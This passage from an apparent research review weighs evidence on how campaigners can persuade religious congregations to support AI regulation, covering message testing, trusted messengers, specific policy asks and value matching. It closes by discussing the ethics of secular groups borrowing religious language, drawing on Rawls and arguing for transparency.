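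There is some evidence that messages can prompt this kind of action. In the climate megastudy, Goldwert and colleagues asked 31,324 Americans to take several actions, including writing to a representative, and then delivered the letters. In the control group, 41% wrote one. A message that presented environmental protection as patriotic raised the odds of writing by a factor of 1.27, which implies that about 47% did so. The result held when the researchers counted only letters in favour of climate action. But this was an exploratory analysis, and writing a letter during a survey is much easier than finding a phone number and calling.

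Actions that take more money or effort are harder to influence. None of the messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations, although the purity message in Goldwert and colleagues' study did. Goldwert and colleagues also had participants write about whether America's natural world should stay pure and sacred, which may have involved them more than reading alone. A church that wants its members to contact legislators could copy this by setting aside ten minutes after the service for them to write or phone.

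### Practical implications

The best-supported advice is to test messages before spreading them. The study of climate sceptics found that articles' actual effects differed from the predicted ones. Hewitt and colleagues similarly found that common theories of persuasion predicted little about which political advertisements worked. Small organisations can't afford the thousands of participants a reliable test needs, so they would do better to pool their money for one good experiment than to run several weak ones.

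The evidence for choosing messengers the audience already trusts is moderate. It rests mainly on the Collins experiment, and studies of clergy endorsements have found mixed results. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI, which suggests looking for an independent evaluator who shares the audience's faith. However, people may trust someone to regulate AI without changing their minds on that person's advice, and no experiment has tested this kind of evaluator as a messenger.

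There is weak to moderate evidence that asking for specific measures helps. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment and Engagious's focus groups both suggest it does, but neither study varied only how specific the request was. The advice is still sensible, because listeners may not connect a general moral concern with a particular bill on their own.

There is moderate evidence that measuring an audience's values instead of guessing them helps avoid mistakes, but only weak evidence that it brings large gains. In Reinero and colleagues' experiments, messages based on wrong guesses backfired, and correctly matched messages helped only modestly. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found no benefit from matching. A pastor can ask members what worries them about AI, but a campaigner who can't ask should appeal to the value of care.

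### Borrowed religious language

Much of this advice could help a secular organisation use religion as a tool, and many believers would object. A campaigner who quotes Genesis without believing it may be manipulating people, even if the policy is good. He gives his listeners a reason that did not persuade him, and he may leave out parts of their tradition that conflict with his message, such as the belief that God controls the earth's future. If a congregation learns that a consultant chose the campaign's Bible verses because they tested well, it could come to distrust the campaign and the pastor who took part.

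People can honestly argue from premises they do not hold. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1997) accepted this if speakers are sincere, explain their intentions and make clear that they do not themselves assert the premises. An atheist could tell a church that she does not share its faith but thinks its teaching on human dignity supports independent testing of AI systems, and then ask its members to correct her if she has misunderstood that teaching.

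Being open about who wrote a message might make it less persuasive. Feinberg and Willer suggested that their purity text may have worked because conservatives thought its author was a fellow conservative. Researchers could test this for AI by giving two groups the same religious argument and telling only one that a secular group wrote it. If the argument persuaded only the people who weren't told, that would be a good reason not to use it, because its success would depend on a false impression.

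The best reply to the charge of manipulation is that believers can make the case themselves. The Southern Baptist Convention and Pope Leo have both called for moral limits on AI in terms their own members recognise. Secular researchers can help by supplying facts and answering questions, without writing any theology. Hayhoe et al.'s experiment suggests that leaving out the theology would lose little persuasive effect, since removing the Christian framing from a climate lecture at evangelical colleges hardly reduced its effect. Paying clergy to speak would invite the charge of manipulation again unless they disclosed the payment.

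Campaigners who encourage congregations to study AI for themselves give up control over what believers ask for. A congregation may decide that protecting jobs or keeping chatbots away from children matters more than independent testing.
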